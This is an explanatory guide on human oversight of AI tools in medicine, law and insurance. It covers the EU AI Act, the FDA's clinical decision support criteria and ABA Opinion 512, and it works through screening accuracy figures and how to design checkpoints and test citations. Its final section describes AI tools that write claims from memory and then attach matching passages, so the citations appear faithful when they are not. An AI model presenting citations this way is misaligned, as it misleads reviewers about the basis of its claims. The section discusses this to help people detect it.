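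The high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices. Lawmakers chose to fix these dates rather than tie them to the arrival of the missing standards. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems for public authorities, including public insurers, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

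One part of the Act does let human review remove a duty, and the Commission has been much more specific there about what the reviewer must do. Since August 2026, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest has had to label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The final guidelines on this duty appeared in November 2026. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that reviewers must at least check the facts, and that "cursory editorial approval" doesn't count. If AI makes a substantive change after the sign-off, the exception no longer applies. A research firm that publishes AI-drafted reports on public health would need to make sure nobody runs the text through the tool again after the last human check.

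### The FDA's four criteria for clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as devices. A 2016 law took certain decision-support software for health professionals out of the definition of a device. The FDA explains how it interprets that law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it reissued on 29 January 2026 with a minor correction to a version from earlier that month. To stay outside the definition, software must meet all four of these criteria:

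1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records, clinical studies or practice guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
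4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she makes a decision about an individual patient.

The third criterion normally excludes software that gives one specific answer. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the criteria in every other respect, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements.

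For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the developer state the software's purpose and its intended users and patients. The developer should list the information the software needs, explain how to obtain it, and describe in plain language how the algorithm was developed and tested. This description should include enough about the data and results for a doctor to judge whether they apply to her patients. The software's output should include relevant facts about the individual patient and point out what is unknown, such as a missing test result. These recommendations apply however complex or proprietary the software is. The FDA also warns against information overload and advises developers to put the most relevant details first.

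Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. An alarm that detects sepsis from a patient's records is therefore a device, even if it lists every measurement that triggered it. The FDA connects this rule to automation bias, which it expects to increase when people must act urgently.

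Two of the FDA's examples are almost identical except for what they show the doctor. One is software that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient by searching a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographic details. The doctor has time to assess the results and can see how the developer selected the studies, which full reports the software relied on, how strong each study was, and which ones best match the patient. The software also explains the ranking and shows the warnings from each drug's label. It meets the fourth criterion, so it isn't a device if it also meets the other three.

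The software in the other example ranks treatments for depression. It also searches a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographics, and the doctor has time to consider the result. But she can't get the full study reports, and the software doesn't identify the closest matches to her patient or provide the warnings from the labels. Nothing in the two descriptions suggests that this software is less accurate than the first, but the FDA considers it a device because the doctor can't independently review the basis of the list.

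Showing sources isn't always enough. In a third example, the software suggests what to do after a mammogram, using an algorithm that its developer trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails because the doctor can't tell which parts of the record it considered, whether the developer tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A developer could supply the first two in ordinary documentation. The last would require something closer to an explanation of the model, which may not accurately reflect how the model produced its recommendation.

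The FDA's heart failure examples suggest how the agency would classify the doctor's tool for the heart tablet. Software that lists treatment options based on the patient's disease stage and clinical guidelines can fall outside the device definition if it meets the fourth criterion. Software that uses daily heart rate and oxygen readings to predict a heart failure admission is a device. If the developer of the tablet tool added such a prediction, that function would be a device even if the display stayed just as clear.

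Software outside the device definition doesn't need the FDA's clearance or approval, so the doctor's own review partly takes the place of the regulator's. But the criterion is about what the developer intends doctors to be able to do. The FDA says only that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their design achieves this, and it doesn't ask for a detection rate. The cancer software is unregulated because of its study reports, which a busy doctor might never open.

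In the US, the doctor's role can take a tool out of regulation, but the FDA does not exempt a tool merely because a doctor is involved. It still regulates the depression software, for example, even though a doctor makes the final decision. The FDA therefore does not accept the argument the European Commission rejected.

### Why lawyers answer for work that AI produced

Legal ethics rules regulate the lawyer and let her choose the tool. The American Bar Association (ABA) applied its model rules to generative AI in *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), which is advisory; the binding rules come from the states. Under the opinion, a lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and can't do, but she needn't become an AI expert. She remains fully responsible for the work whatever level of review she chooses, and she can't leave advice or negotiation to the tool alone. She must check everything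 before she files it in court, including the citations, since some lawyers have filed citations to cases that didn't exist and learned of the error from judges.

How much checking is enough depends on the tool and the task. The ABA gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. She may not have to read all of them if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set, compared its summaries with the contracts and found them accurate.

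That is sensible, but the opinion doesn't specify how large the smaller set should be. Suppose she checks the tool's summaries of 30 contracts chosen at random from 1,000 and finds no mistakes. She can be 95% confident only that the tool gets fewer than about one summary in ten wrong, so nearly 100 of the 1,000 could still be faulty. That error rate may be acceptable if she is looking for contracts to renegotiate, but probably not if missing one clause could cause an acquisition to fail.

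Under the opinion, lawyers who run a firm should also set clear policies on AI and make sure that staff are trained. A lawyer who takes 15 minutes to enter information into a drafting tool can charge for those minutes and for the time she spends reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. Because she can bill for review, the fee rules give her no reason to skip it.

Singapore's Ministry of Law took a similar position in its March 2026 guide to generative AI for the legal sector. The guide focuses on professional ethics, confidentiality and transparency, and leaves lawyers ultimately responsible for their work product.

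Neither document prohibits a black-box output. A lawyer could responsibly sign an unexplained chatbot memo after researching every point again, though she would have saved little time. Under a responsibility rule, an inspectable workflow is useful in practice because it makes adequate checking faster. The rule doesn't specify which features a buyer needs for that.

### Comparing the three kinds of rule

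| | Capable-overseer rule | Reviewable-basis rule | Responsibility rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | FDA's fourth criterion | ABA's Formal Opinion 512 |
| Who has to act | The provider and the organisation that uses the tool | The software's developer | The professional and the firm's managers |
| What a buyer should look for | Override and stop controls, and staff with training, authority and time | Sources, inputs and limitations that the user has time to read | An affordable way to check the work before signing |
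| What can still go wrong | A capable overseer has too little information to find the error | The professional has the information but doesn't read it | The professional answers for an error that she had no realistic chance of finding |

Meeting one rule doesn't satisfy another. The FDA's cancer software might not be regulated as a device in the US and still be high-risk in the EU, if it counts there as a medical device that needs an independent assessment. The doctor who uses it would be responsible for her prescription in both places. A hospital that buys software for several countries should therefore list each country's requirements and choose software that meets the strictest combination, unless it is willing to run different versions in different countries.

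When neither of the first two columns applies, as with the insurer's coverage decision, the buyer has to set its own requirements, which it can borrow from both columns. The insurer could give the analyst written authority to reject the tool's output, as Article 26 would require, and insist on the study reports and selection reasons that the FDA expects of the cancer software.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

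In public debate, people often call for a human in the loop without making these distinctions. Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made by algorithms alone, others required that officials keep their discretion, and others called for "meaningful" human input.

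Green's first objection is that the policies assume people can do a job that the evidence suggests they mostly fail at. Reviewers often can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one, and they override algorithms in the wrong cases. His second objection is that when reviewers can't provide the protection a policy promises, the policy makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. An agency can answer criticism of the algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and that official's presence also helps the agency and the vendor avoid blame.

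He would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification and reject it.

This criticism applies only partly to the AI Act. Under the Commission's draft, a provider can't use a reviewer to avoid the Act's other requirements, and Article 14 presents oversight mainly as protection against risks that remain after the provider has met those requirements. But this holds only for high-risk systems. Many tools for professionals are outside that category, and their vendors can still offer the human reviewer as the main safeguard.

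Another reply is that a reviewer who misses many errors may still be worth having. Suppose the eligibility tool refuses a patient the heart tablet because their latest test results are missing from the file. The patient needs someone who can look at the results and reverse the refusal, even if that person's routine checks of other files achieve little. Green could accept this, because he objects to relying on oversight without evidence and doesn't argue for removing people altogether. An agency could also test the narrower claim that reviewers correct errors once a patient points them out.

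Green studied government, where caseworkers have to use whatever system their agency bought. The findings may apply less to doctors and lawyers who have specialist training and can refuse a bad tool. This probably describes a partner in a law firm, but it is less true of the partner's trainee, or of a hospital doctor whose employer has built the tool into the patient record.

Green's demand for evidence seems right for professional tools too, and none of the three kinds of rule clearly meets it. Article 14 comes closest, because a regulator could ask how a provider knows that people can oversee its system "effectively". Without waiting for a regulator, a buyer can ask the vendor what share of planted errors reviewers found when they used the tool and, if the vendor has no answer, run its own trial before signing.

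### Elish's moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, describes how the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. She named this after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

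One of her cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. They misjudged what was happening, made the accident worse, and received much of the blame.

A responsibility rule can create the same problem in an office. Suppose the insurer's tool fills a table with 2,000 values, and the vendor's manual tells users to verify each one against its source. At 30 seconds a value, that would take almost 17 hours, but the analyst has only an afternoon. She checks what she can and signs, and a wrong value gets through. The vendor can show that following its instructions would have caught the error, and the insurer can show that a qualified person approved the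 table. Careful source links make matters worse for her in one respect, because they prove she could have found this particular mistake.

Oversight rules may give the manual more weight in such a dispute. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the International Association of Privacy Professionals expects that how closely a person followed the provider's instructions will matter if the technology causes harm and someone questions compliance.

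The best defence of responsibility rules is that clients and patients need someone who can't shift responsibility to somebody else. If a lawyer could blame the software, her client might have to pursue a vendor with whom he has no contract. A lawyer who must answer for the work also has a strong reason to refuse tools she can't check.

Holding the analyst responsible also doesn't have to mean excusing everyone else. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act place oversight duties on the provider and the deployer, not directly on the individual overseer. The ABA likewise expects a firm's managers to set policies and train staff. In the insurer's case, an investigator who applied these ideas would ask who wrote an instruction that nobody could follow and who allowed only an afternoon for it. This works in principle, but the analyst may not have the money or seniority to make anyone ask these questions.

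Elish's criticism is also limited to people with little control. If the analyst had eight values to check, a free afternoon and a link for each value, and signed without opening any of the links, she would deserve much of the blame. Cases between eight values and 2,000 are harder, but a buyer can settle many of them before anything goes wrong. The insurer could specify which values the analyst must check, allow enough hours to check them, and state in writing that she isn't personally answerable for the rest.

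## Dividing the work into steps that a professional can check and change

Before the insurer can specify which values the analyst must check, it must know which steps produce them. A developer or an experienced user can work this out by naming the decision, listing the judgements it depends on, defining each step's inputs and outputs, choosing the checkpoints, and deciding what the user may edit. A team that starts with the software's features instead may build a careful check on something that doesn't affect the decision.

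### From the decision to the steps

Suppose the insurer now wants to review its policy on the whole class of drugs that the heart tablet belongs to. The committee could ask, "Should we pay for any of these drugs for adults with chronic heart failure who already receive standard care?" This question specifies the patients and the comparison, and the committee can add the outcome it cares about, hospital admissions, and the smallest reduction that would change its vote. A request to "summarise the evidence on these drugs" doesn't state a decision, so nobody could tell from it whether a study of walking distance is relevant.

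The analyst then lists the judgements the work requires: whether a study covers the right patients and makes a fair comparison, which reported number is the main result, whether two reports describe the same trial, and whether the trials are similar enough to combine. Each judgement needs its own step, or at least its own column in a table. If one step both picks the patient group and reads off the number, an analyst who sees an incorrect figure of 38% can't tell which part failed.

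Adding steps doesn't necessarily make a tool better. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) cites work by Akinseloyin and colleagues, who got good results by averaging relevance scores from several cheap models. Having models debate or adjudicate didn't consistently help. It makes sense to separate a step if a person could recognise a mistake in its output or test it without running the rest.

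For each step, the team writes down the input, the rule and the output. ARISMA advises reviewers to write inclusion criteria as decision rules that explicitly state the population, study design, dates, language and treatment of edge cases such as conference abstracts. "Recent trials of good quality" would not count as a decision rule. ARISMA also suggests using AI to test the criteria before screening starts, by inventing borderline studies and checking whether different wordings lead to different decisions.

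The output needs a value for "can't tell". In the study by Figalová and colleagues, screeners could mark an abstract as unclear, which counted as keeping it. A tool may also lack the document it needs. *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages* reports that Elicit ranked 5,000 records in July 2026 and advanced 20 to full-text screening, but could not access the full text of ten. A reviewer checked all 20, and the team retrieved and assessed six of the missing ten separately. None met all the criteria, which the tool could not have established without the full text.

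Whether users can edit a setting should depend on whether they know more about it than the tool's developers do. The analyst knows which patients the insurer covers, so she should control the inclusion rules. She probably doesn't know how the number of abstracts sent to the model at once affects its accuracy, so the tool should show her that setting but keep it fixed. *Composable Building Blocks for Controllable and Transparent Interactive AI Systems* (Vanbrabant, Rovelo Ruiz and Vanacken, 2025) describes a prototype that predicts heart disease with three models. Its users can edit the filter that rejects unsuitable inputs, the set of models, and the rules that override unacceptable predictions. The paper doesn't report a test with users, so it offers a design idea but no evidence that people use such controls well.

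### Choosing between a fixed workflow and an agent

In a fixed workflow, the developer sets the order of the steps in advance, while an agent chooses its next step based on what it has just found.

A fixed workflow suits work that follows a known method and that somebody else may need to repeat or challenge, such as the insurer's review. Because every abstract goes through the same screening step, the team can measure how often that step fails and knows in advance where to put a checkpoint. But a fixed workflow can't investigate anything unexpected. If a trial report mentions that its investigators changed the main outcome halfway through, a workflow without a step for this will extract the new outcome and move to the next step.

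An agent suits questions where nobody can list the steps beforehand. To find out why the outcome changed, it might look up the trial's registration, then a regulator's assessment, and then a later correction in the journal. Another trial might need a completely different search. An agent's reliability is harder to measure because two runs may involve different steps. None of the screening tests described below covers an agent that plans its own work.

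The insurer could use both an agent and a fixed workflow. The agent could explore the subject before the analyst fixes the criteria, and investigate oddities afterwards. Any trial it found would enter the workflow as a new record and go through the same screening as the others, so the agent could not add a study to the evidence just because it had found it.

Checkpoints for an agent have to be tied to specific actions, because nobody knows in advance when it will take them. The insurer could require the agent to stop before it discards a source, changes an inclusion rule or puts a number in the results table. A single checkpoint on the plan wouldn't cover these actions, since the agent can revise the plan later.

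### Where to put the checkpoints

A checkpoint costs time and attention, and reviewers tire, so the team can't put one after every step. It should consider how much an error would cost, whether someone could reverse it later, and whether a person looking at the screen could recognise it. For the insurer, the results might look like this:

| Possible error | Cost | Can someone reverse it? | Can the analyst recognise it? | Suitable check |
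|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search misses a large trial | High | Only if somebody hears of the trial | No, because nothing appears on the screen | Test the search on trials she already knows |
| Screening rejects a relevant abstract | High if the trial is large | Yes, but only if someone reopens the rejection | Usually, if she reads it | Review rejections before the next step |
| Screening keeps an irrelevant abstract | A few minutes of reading | Yes, at full text | Yes | None at this step |
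| A wrong number enters the results table | High | Yes, until the committee votes | Yes, by comparing it with the report | Confirm each number that affects the combined result |
| The summary overstates the result | High | Yes, until the committee votes | Yes, if she has the results table | Approve the text before release |

Missing a trial is a serious error, but an "approve search results" button would do very little to help the analyst catch it, because she can't see what is absent. She needs to test the search instead. ARISMA recommends that reviewers draw up a small set of studies that the search must find, and treats a search that misses any of them as a failure. According to slides from the National Academies, though, reviewers can evaluate automated searches only in retrospect, against studies they already know about. If the analyst's known trials are all famous, the search may find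 them all and still miss an obscure one.

When a tool screens abstracts, rejecting a relevant one is a more serious error than including an irrelevant one, because only the included abstracts are checked again at full text. A tool that has the analyst approve its inclusions but hides its rejections therefore puts the check on the less serious error.

The committee's vote also needs a checkpoint, because the insurer can't easily withdraw a drug once patients have started it. The vote should come after the analyst has confirmed the numbers.

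### ARISMA's rules on which values need human confirmation

ARISMA, published in August 2026, sorts the values that a tool extracts into three classes. The AI may fill in descriptive fields, such as a study's country and design, which a person then verifies quickly. For interpretive fields, such as themes, mechanisms and barriers to treatment, the AI may suggest an entry, but people have to do the coding and settle disagreements. Critical quantitative fields include sample sizes, event counts, effect estimates, confidence intervals and follow-up times. A person must confirm each of these against the source before it enters the synthesis, partly because models extract numbers less reliably than descriptions.

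The classes make a large table more manageable. Suppose the insurer's 2,000 values come from 100 trials with 20 fields each, and that six fields are critical, four interpretive and ten descriptive. At 30 seconds a value, the analyst could confirm the 600 critical values in five hours instead of spending almost 17 hours on everything. She would still have to code the 400 interpretive values, probably at more than 30 seconds each, and check some of the descriptive ones. This would still take more than an afternoon, so the insurer would have to give her more time or extract fewer fields.

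ARISMA lists the population label as a descriptive field, which would be risky in her case. The original error in the heart tablet review was a correct number for the wrong population, patients with severe disease. A quick look at the label might miss that error, and confirming that 38% appears in the report would not catch it. ARISMA's broader principle is that a value needs more checking the more it affects the combined result, so the insurer should treat the patient group as critical whenever it determines which number goes into the table.

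ARISMA is a proposal, not an adopted standard. Two researchers at the University of Southern Denmark developed it and refined it in consultations with 21 researchers and information specialists. The consultations were meant to find gaps, not to test whether reviews that follow the rules contain fewer errors. An organisation can still use ARISMA as a starting point for its own list.

### What Elicit's figures would mean for 4,000 abstracts

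A screening tool's sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of relevant papers that it keeps. Its specificity is the share of irrelevant papers that it rejects. In May 2026, Elicit claimed 97% sensitivity and 93% specificity for its abstract screening.

Suppose the insurer's search returns 4,000 abstracts, of which 100 are relevant. By Elicit's figures, the tool would keep 97 of the relevant abstracts and lose three. It would also keep 7% of the 3,900 irrelevant ones, or 273, so the analyst would have to check the full text of 370 papers instead of 4,000. Elicit's figures for two human reviewers working together are 98% sensitivity and 69% specificity, which means they would lose two relevant papers and pass on 1,307 in total. The advantage Elicit claims is therefore mostly a reduction in reading.

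Elicit also reports 95% recall for its search, and 99.5% sensitivity with 70% specificity for full-text screening. At those screening rates, the tool would keep 96 or 97 of the relevant papers and about 82 of the 273 irrelevant ones. A person would then have to remove the irrelevant papers, which would make up nearly half of the resulting list.

The errors also accumulate. Multiplying 95%, 97% and 99.5% gives about 92%, so the whole workflow would lose roughly one relevant paper in 12. Most of that loss happens in the search, before the analyst sees anything.

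The multiplication assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that a paper the search is likely to miss is no more likely than any other to fail screening. This is doubtful, because a trial with a vague title and a short abstract may be hard both to find and to classify. Overall recall could be as high as 95% if the same papers are difficult at every step, and would be 91.5% if each step has difficulty with different papers, because the losses would then add up to 8.5%. This range is narrow, so independence matters less than whether the rates would hold for the insurer's papers.

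Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues describe how they measured the rates in a conference abstract, *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*. They compared the tool's decisions with those in published reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous reviews of medical evidence. Four of the eight authors work at Elicit and four at Pfizer. They tested the search on 888 reviews, abstract screening on 108 and full-text screening on 74, so the three rates don't cover the same papers. They used only open-access papers for full-text screening.

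About 15% of the abstracts in the test were relevant, compared with 2.5% in the insurer's case. In the test, 70% of the abstracts that the tool kept were relevant. With the same error rates, the tool would keep 370 abstracts in the analyst's review, and only 97 of them (26%) would be relevant, because more of what it screens is irrelevant.

She can't easily verify the 97% herself. The tool rejects 3,630 abstracts, three of them wrongly. If she reads 300 rejections at random, there is about a 77% chance that she finds no mistakes. Even then, she can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of the rejections are wrong, so she could still lose up to about 36 relevant papers. She could instead test the tool on abstracts she already knows are relevant, but it would have to keep all of about 100 before she could rule out a sensitivity below 97%. Her whole review contains only 100 relevant abstracts,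 so she would need to borrow labelled ones from earlier reviews of similar drugs.

### How screening tools did in other tests

Independent researchers got a much worse result from an earlier version of Elicit. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, ran it in February and March 2025 on the questions from four finished reviews. On average, it identified 39.5% of the relevant studies, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. Elicit's search then returned only its 500 top-ranked papers. It can now gather up to 40,000 and also run conventional keyword searches, so the 39.5% figure doesn't apply to the current version.

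The screening result from the same test is harder to dismiss. Elicit's search found 104 of the 195 studies included in the four original reviews, and its screening then rejected 34 of those 104, about a third. The company reported in *How we evaluated Elicit Systematic Review* (2025) that its screening correctly kept 94% of papers. Lau and Golder chose very recent reviews so that the model would not have seen them in training. Published Cochrane reviews may well be in a model's training data, which would make a test based on them easier. However, Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the original reviews had missed.

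Figalová and colleagues compared people and AI models on screening 1,131 abstracts about the social meaning of eye gaze, a subject where relevance is often a matter of interpretation. One researcher, a team of four trained assistants, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each kept between 82% and 83% of the 316 studies found eligible. Google's Gemini 3.1 kept 84% but left people more papers to read. The true rates may be lower, because nobody read the full text of papers rejected by every screener used to select papers for full review.

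In health economics, the insurer's own field, *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues, 2026) tested a platform called Nested Knowledge on studies of the cost of pancreatic cancer. The platform kept between 82% and 87% of the relevant abstracts. An unreviewed preprint, *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence System for Systematic Literature Review* (Kallmes, Thurnham and colleagues, 2026), reports 82% to 97% for the company's own screening model, which puts the outside test at the low end of that range.

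Some results are better. In *Accelerating the pace and accuracy of systematic reviews using AI*, the GPT-4 application Review Copilot kept 99.2% of relevant abstracts across four datasets and rejected 83.6% of the others. In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, the ISLaR platform kept 90% of relevant abstracts, but the test included only 160 abstracts. Human reviewers also miss relevant studies. The randomised trial *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* based that figure on almost 25,000 decisions by 280 volunteers.

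| Who or what screened | Test | Relevant abstracts lost per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Review Copilot | *Accelerating the pace and accuracy of systematic reviews using AI* | 1 |
| Elicit, 2026 | The company's own figures | 3 |
| ISLaR | *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* | 10 |
| One person | *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* | 13 |
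| Nested Knowledge | Wang-Silvanto and colleagues | 13 to 18 |
| One researcher, a team of four, or GPT-5.4 | Figalová and colleagues | 17 to 18 |
| Elicit, early 2025 | Lau and Golder | 33 |

The tests used different papers, so the table isn't a ranking of the tools. It suggests that the subject and the criteria matter at least as much as the software. The insurer's review should be one of the easier kinds, because drug trials have clearly defined patients, treatments and outcomes. Elicit's 97% is therefore plausible for this review, but the insurer shouldn't assume it.

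ARISMA deals with this uncertainty by requiring evidence that a tool works before it can reject papers unchecked. At the lowest level of trust, the AI only ranks abstracts for people to read. At the next, it may recommend rejections, and a person checks every one until the tool reaches a sensitivity that the team set in advance. For reviews that support guidelines or combine results statistically, the AI may act as a second reviewer, but it can't be the only one to reject a paper unless it has been validated in that subject. The insurer's review is in this last group, so without that validation someone would have to read all 4,000 abstracts, which takes about 33 hours at 30 seconds each.

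Garrison (2026) used GPT-5 and ASReview, a tool that learns from reviewers' decisions, to rank the abstracts for several Cochrane reviews. Both tools placed some of the studies that the reviews had included well down the list, where someone who stopped reading partway could miss them. Garrison concluded that people still had to read every abstract. Spending 33 hours on that seems reasonable for a decision about a whole class of drugs, but probably not for a quick briefing that nobody will base a funding decision on.

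### What users gain by changing the steps

A vendor can't know every local rule. For example, if the insurer doesn't pay for a drug that some trials use as a comparison, those trials won't help the committee. A vendor would have no reason to build in a criterion for this, but the analyst can add one in a minute.

She may also know things that aren't in the criteria, such as that an early trial used the manufacturer's code number instead of the drug's name. She can write this knowledge into the search, or an organisation can train a model on experts' past decisions. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small model this way, using a review for which people had rated more than 8,500 abstracts. The trained model kept 91% of the studies that the human coder had included and rejected 86% of the rest, far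 better than the untrained version. The test used the full dataset, which probably included abstracts from the model's training, so the model might do worse on new ones. Training also requires thousands of ratings first, so it makes sense for a review that an organisation updates every year but not for a single question.

Editable steps are most useful because they let the user correct the one that failed. In Lau and Golder's test, a black-box tool would have shown only that 125 of the 195 studies were missing. Elicit's step-by-step output showed that the search had missed 91 of them and screening had rejected the other 34. These failures need different fixes. The researchers could change the screening criteria, but this had no effect on which 500 papers the search returned, so rewording the criteria could not have recovered the 91. At least 76 of those were in the database that Elicit searched,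 so more searches or a longer list of results might have found them.

One of the 34 rejected studies met all the inclusion criteria. It scored 4.8, and the tool kept only studies that scored above 4.8. A reviewer who saw this could override the decision without changing anything else.

### How changes go wrong

Wang-Silvanto and colleagues used a sensible-looking but untested rule that excluded most of the papers a conventional review had included. Their tool, Nested Knowledge, had no feature for screening full texts at the time, so they improvised one. They asked the tool to find passages in each paper about the patients, treatment, comparison, outcomes and study design, and kept a paper only if it found all five. The rule kept 17 of 85 papers, while the conventional review had included 61. Study type caused many of the disagreements, possibly because papers don't always state it explicitly.

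They discovered the problem because they had a finished human review to compare with. An analyst who invents a similar rule won't have one, so the tool should make her test the rule first on a sample that people have already judged. It should list every paper whose status changes, since the overall score can stay the same while different papers drop out. Even settings that look purely technical need this test, because Figalová and colleagues found that models recovered fewer eligible studies when they received all the abstracts at once than in batches.

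Under ARISMA, the team also has to repeat the test whenever the model, its version or its settings change, someone amends the criteria or prompts, the mix of papers shifts, or reviewers start overriding the tool more often. A vendor can change a hosted model without telling its customers, so a buyer should ask for notice of such changes in the contract.

Editable criteria would let the insurer's staff choose rules that produce the answer they want, just as the manufacturer could. Suppose the combined reduction in admissions is 17%, and the insurer's finance director would prefer a smaller one. The analyst excludes trials shorter than a year, and the figure falls to 9%. She can defend that rule because short trials provide little evidence of long-term benefit. But even five such optional rules allow 32 versions of the review, and somebody who can see all the results can pick the one they prefer.

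The usual remedy is a locked protocol, a written method that the team sets before it sees the combined result. The analyst must still be able to correct a real mistake, so the tool should accept amendments with a date and a reason, as ARISMA requires. It should also show the result under both the old rule and the new one. If the committee sees 17% and 9% side by side, it can ask why the one-year rule matters. Locking works less well when the analyst already knows the big trials and can guess how each rule will change the total. In that case, someone with no stake in the answer should write the criteria.

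Colleagues can also end up using different criteria without meaning to. One analyst adds a rule about kidney disease to her copy, another doesn't, and six months later the insurer has two reviews that disagree for no medical reason. Elicit lets organisations share templates for particular types of review, which helps if everyone uses the current one. Each template needs an owner and a version number, and each result should include the number of the version that produced it.

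A version number doesn't guarantee the same output, though. Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same instructions and abstracts. The two runs had almost identical sensitivity but disagreed on 94 of the 1,131 papers, including 29 eligible studies that only one run kept. A reviewer could read those 94 papers in under an hour, at 30 seconds each, and could recover studies that either run alone would lose. This won't recover a study that both runs reject. Yamoah and colleagues' model gave identical answers every time, including the same mistakes.

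The hardest errors to find pass every check on an individual step, as duplicate trial reports and mismatched definitions can. For example, one trial reports admissions for heart failure and another reports admissions for any cause. The tool extracts both numbers correctly and the analyst confirms them against their sources, but the next step combines two different measures. Under ARISMA, a person looks for duplicates by examining groups of reports that may belong to one study. The insurer could also add a checkpoint where the analyst compares whole columns of the table, including definitions, dates and hospitals, before the tool combines anything.

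She should also test the whole workflow after any significant change, using an old review whose answer the insurer trusts. A change can improve one step but create too much work at the next. For example, a looser screening rule might keep three more relevant papers but send 500 more to full-text review, where the analyst no longer has time to read them properly. She should compare the old and new lists of trials as well as the final percentages, because two errors in opposite directions can produce the right percentage.

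## Linking each claim to its source and testing the link

When the analyst confirms a number against its source, she may be checking any of several things. A tool with a link on every sentence may have tested only the easiest of them. Five checks are worth separating, and they become slower and harder from top to bottom:

1. **Existence:** the source exists.
2. **Passage:** the quoted words or number appear in it.
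3. **Support:** the passage supports the claim.
4. **Contradiction:** nothing important elsewhere in the source contradicts the claim.
5. **Quality:** the source is good enough for this decision.

Doing the checks in this order saves work, because if a cited trial doesn't exist, nobody needs to assess its quality. Software can check whether a source exists by looking it up in a database, and it can find most quoted passages with a text search. The other three checks require someone to read and use judgment. A second AI model can help, but then the buyer needs to know how often it is wrong.

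### One claim, five checks

Suppose the insurer's tool writes that the heart tablet is "safe for patients with kidney disease". It links to a trial report and quotes the sentence "Treatment did not increase the rate of kidney problems." The report exists and the sentence is on page 7, so the citation passes the existence and passage checks. It fails the support check because the sentence is about patients who developed kidney problems during the trial, while the claim is about patients who had kidney disease before they took the tablet. A green tick for "quotation verified" would be accurate but could still mislead the analyst.

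She could change the claim to "the tablet doesn't cause kidney problems", which the sentence does support. But a table in the appendix shows that 12 patients over 75 stopped taking the tablet because their kidneys got worse, compared with three in the other group. The link leads only to page 7, so to find the table she has to read beyond that passage or ask the tool to search the whole report for evidence against the claim.

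Even a report with no such table might not be good enough. If the trial gave the tablet to only 90 people for 12 weeks, it could easily miss kidney damage that is rare or takes a year to appear.

Real tools also produce output that their sources don't support. *ReviewPilot* (2026) describes an AI system for screening papers and extracting data, where people compared the extracted values with the papers. In a review of biomedical research, they removed labels that the papers didn't support, and in a review of human-computer interaction research, they separated experiments on people from assessments of AI agents.

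Courts see the same problem. According to Mondaq's *AI In The Courtroom*, a man who represented himself before a UK tax tribunal in 2025 used AI to prepare his case. The decisions he cited were real, but he gave no authority for the propositions he relied on. The tribunal suggested that people in his position ask the AI to cite specific paragraphs, so that somebody can check them. In a 2026 case, *Elden*, another tribunal told the party to attach the full judgments, quote from them directly, and confirm in a signed statement that someone had checked every factual statement, case summary and reference. The full judgments let the other side look for contradictions.

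For the quality check, it helps to record a study's strength separately from its relevance. *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (Bouzinier and Etin, 2026) does this for genetics papers, rating how sound the methods were separately from what the study found and how well it applies to the question. A rigorous study that found no effect can therefore get a high rating. The insurer could likewise rate a well-run trial high for strength but low for relevance if the trial's patients were much younger than the insurer's own. Bouzinier and Etin tried their scheme on only six papers to see whether it was workable, so they don't show that it leads to better decisions.

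### Whether the source informed the claim

A citation is accurate if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the tool relied on that source when it produced the claim. A citation can be accurate without being faithful. For example, a language model may have learned the main result of a famous trial during training. When an analyst asks about it, the model can write the answer from memory, and a separate search step can then attach a matching passage.

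Even when a cited passage supports the claim, it matters whether the tool drew its answer from the passage or picked the passage to fit an answer it already had. A tool that picks passages afterward may miss trials that disagree, so five supporting citations may be weaker evidence than they look. If a journal corrects a result from 17% to 11%, a tool that relies on memory might also keep writing 17% and link to the corrected page.

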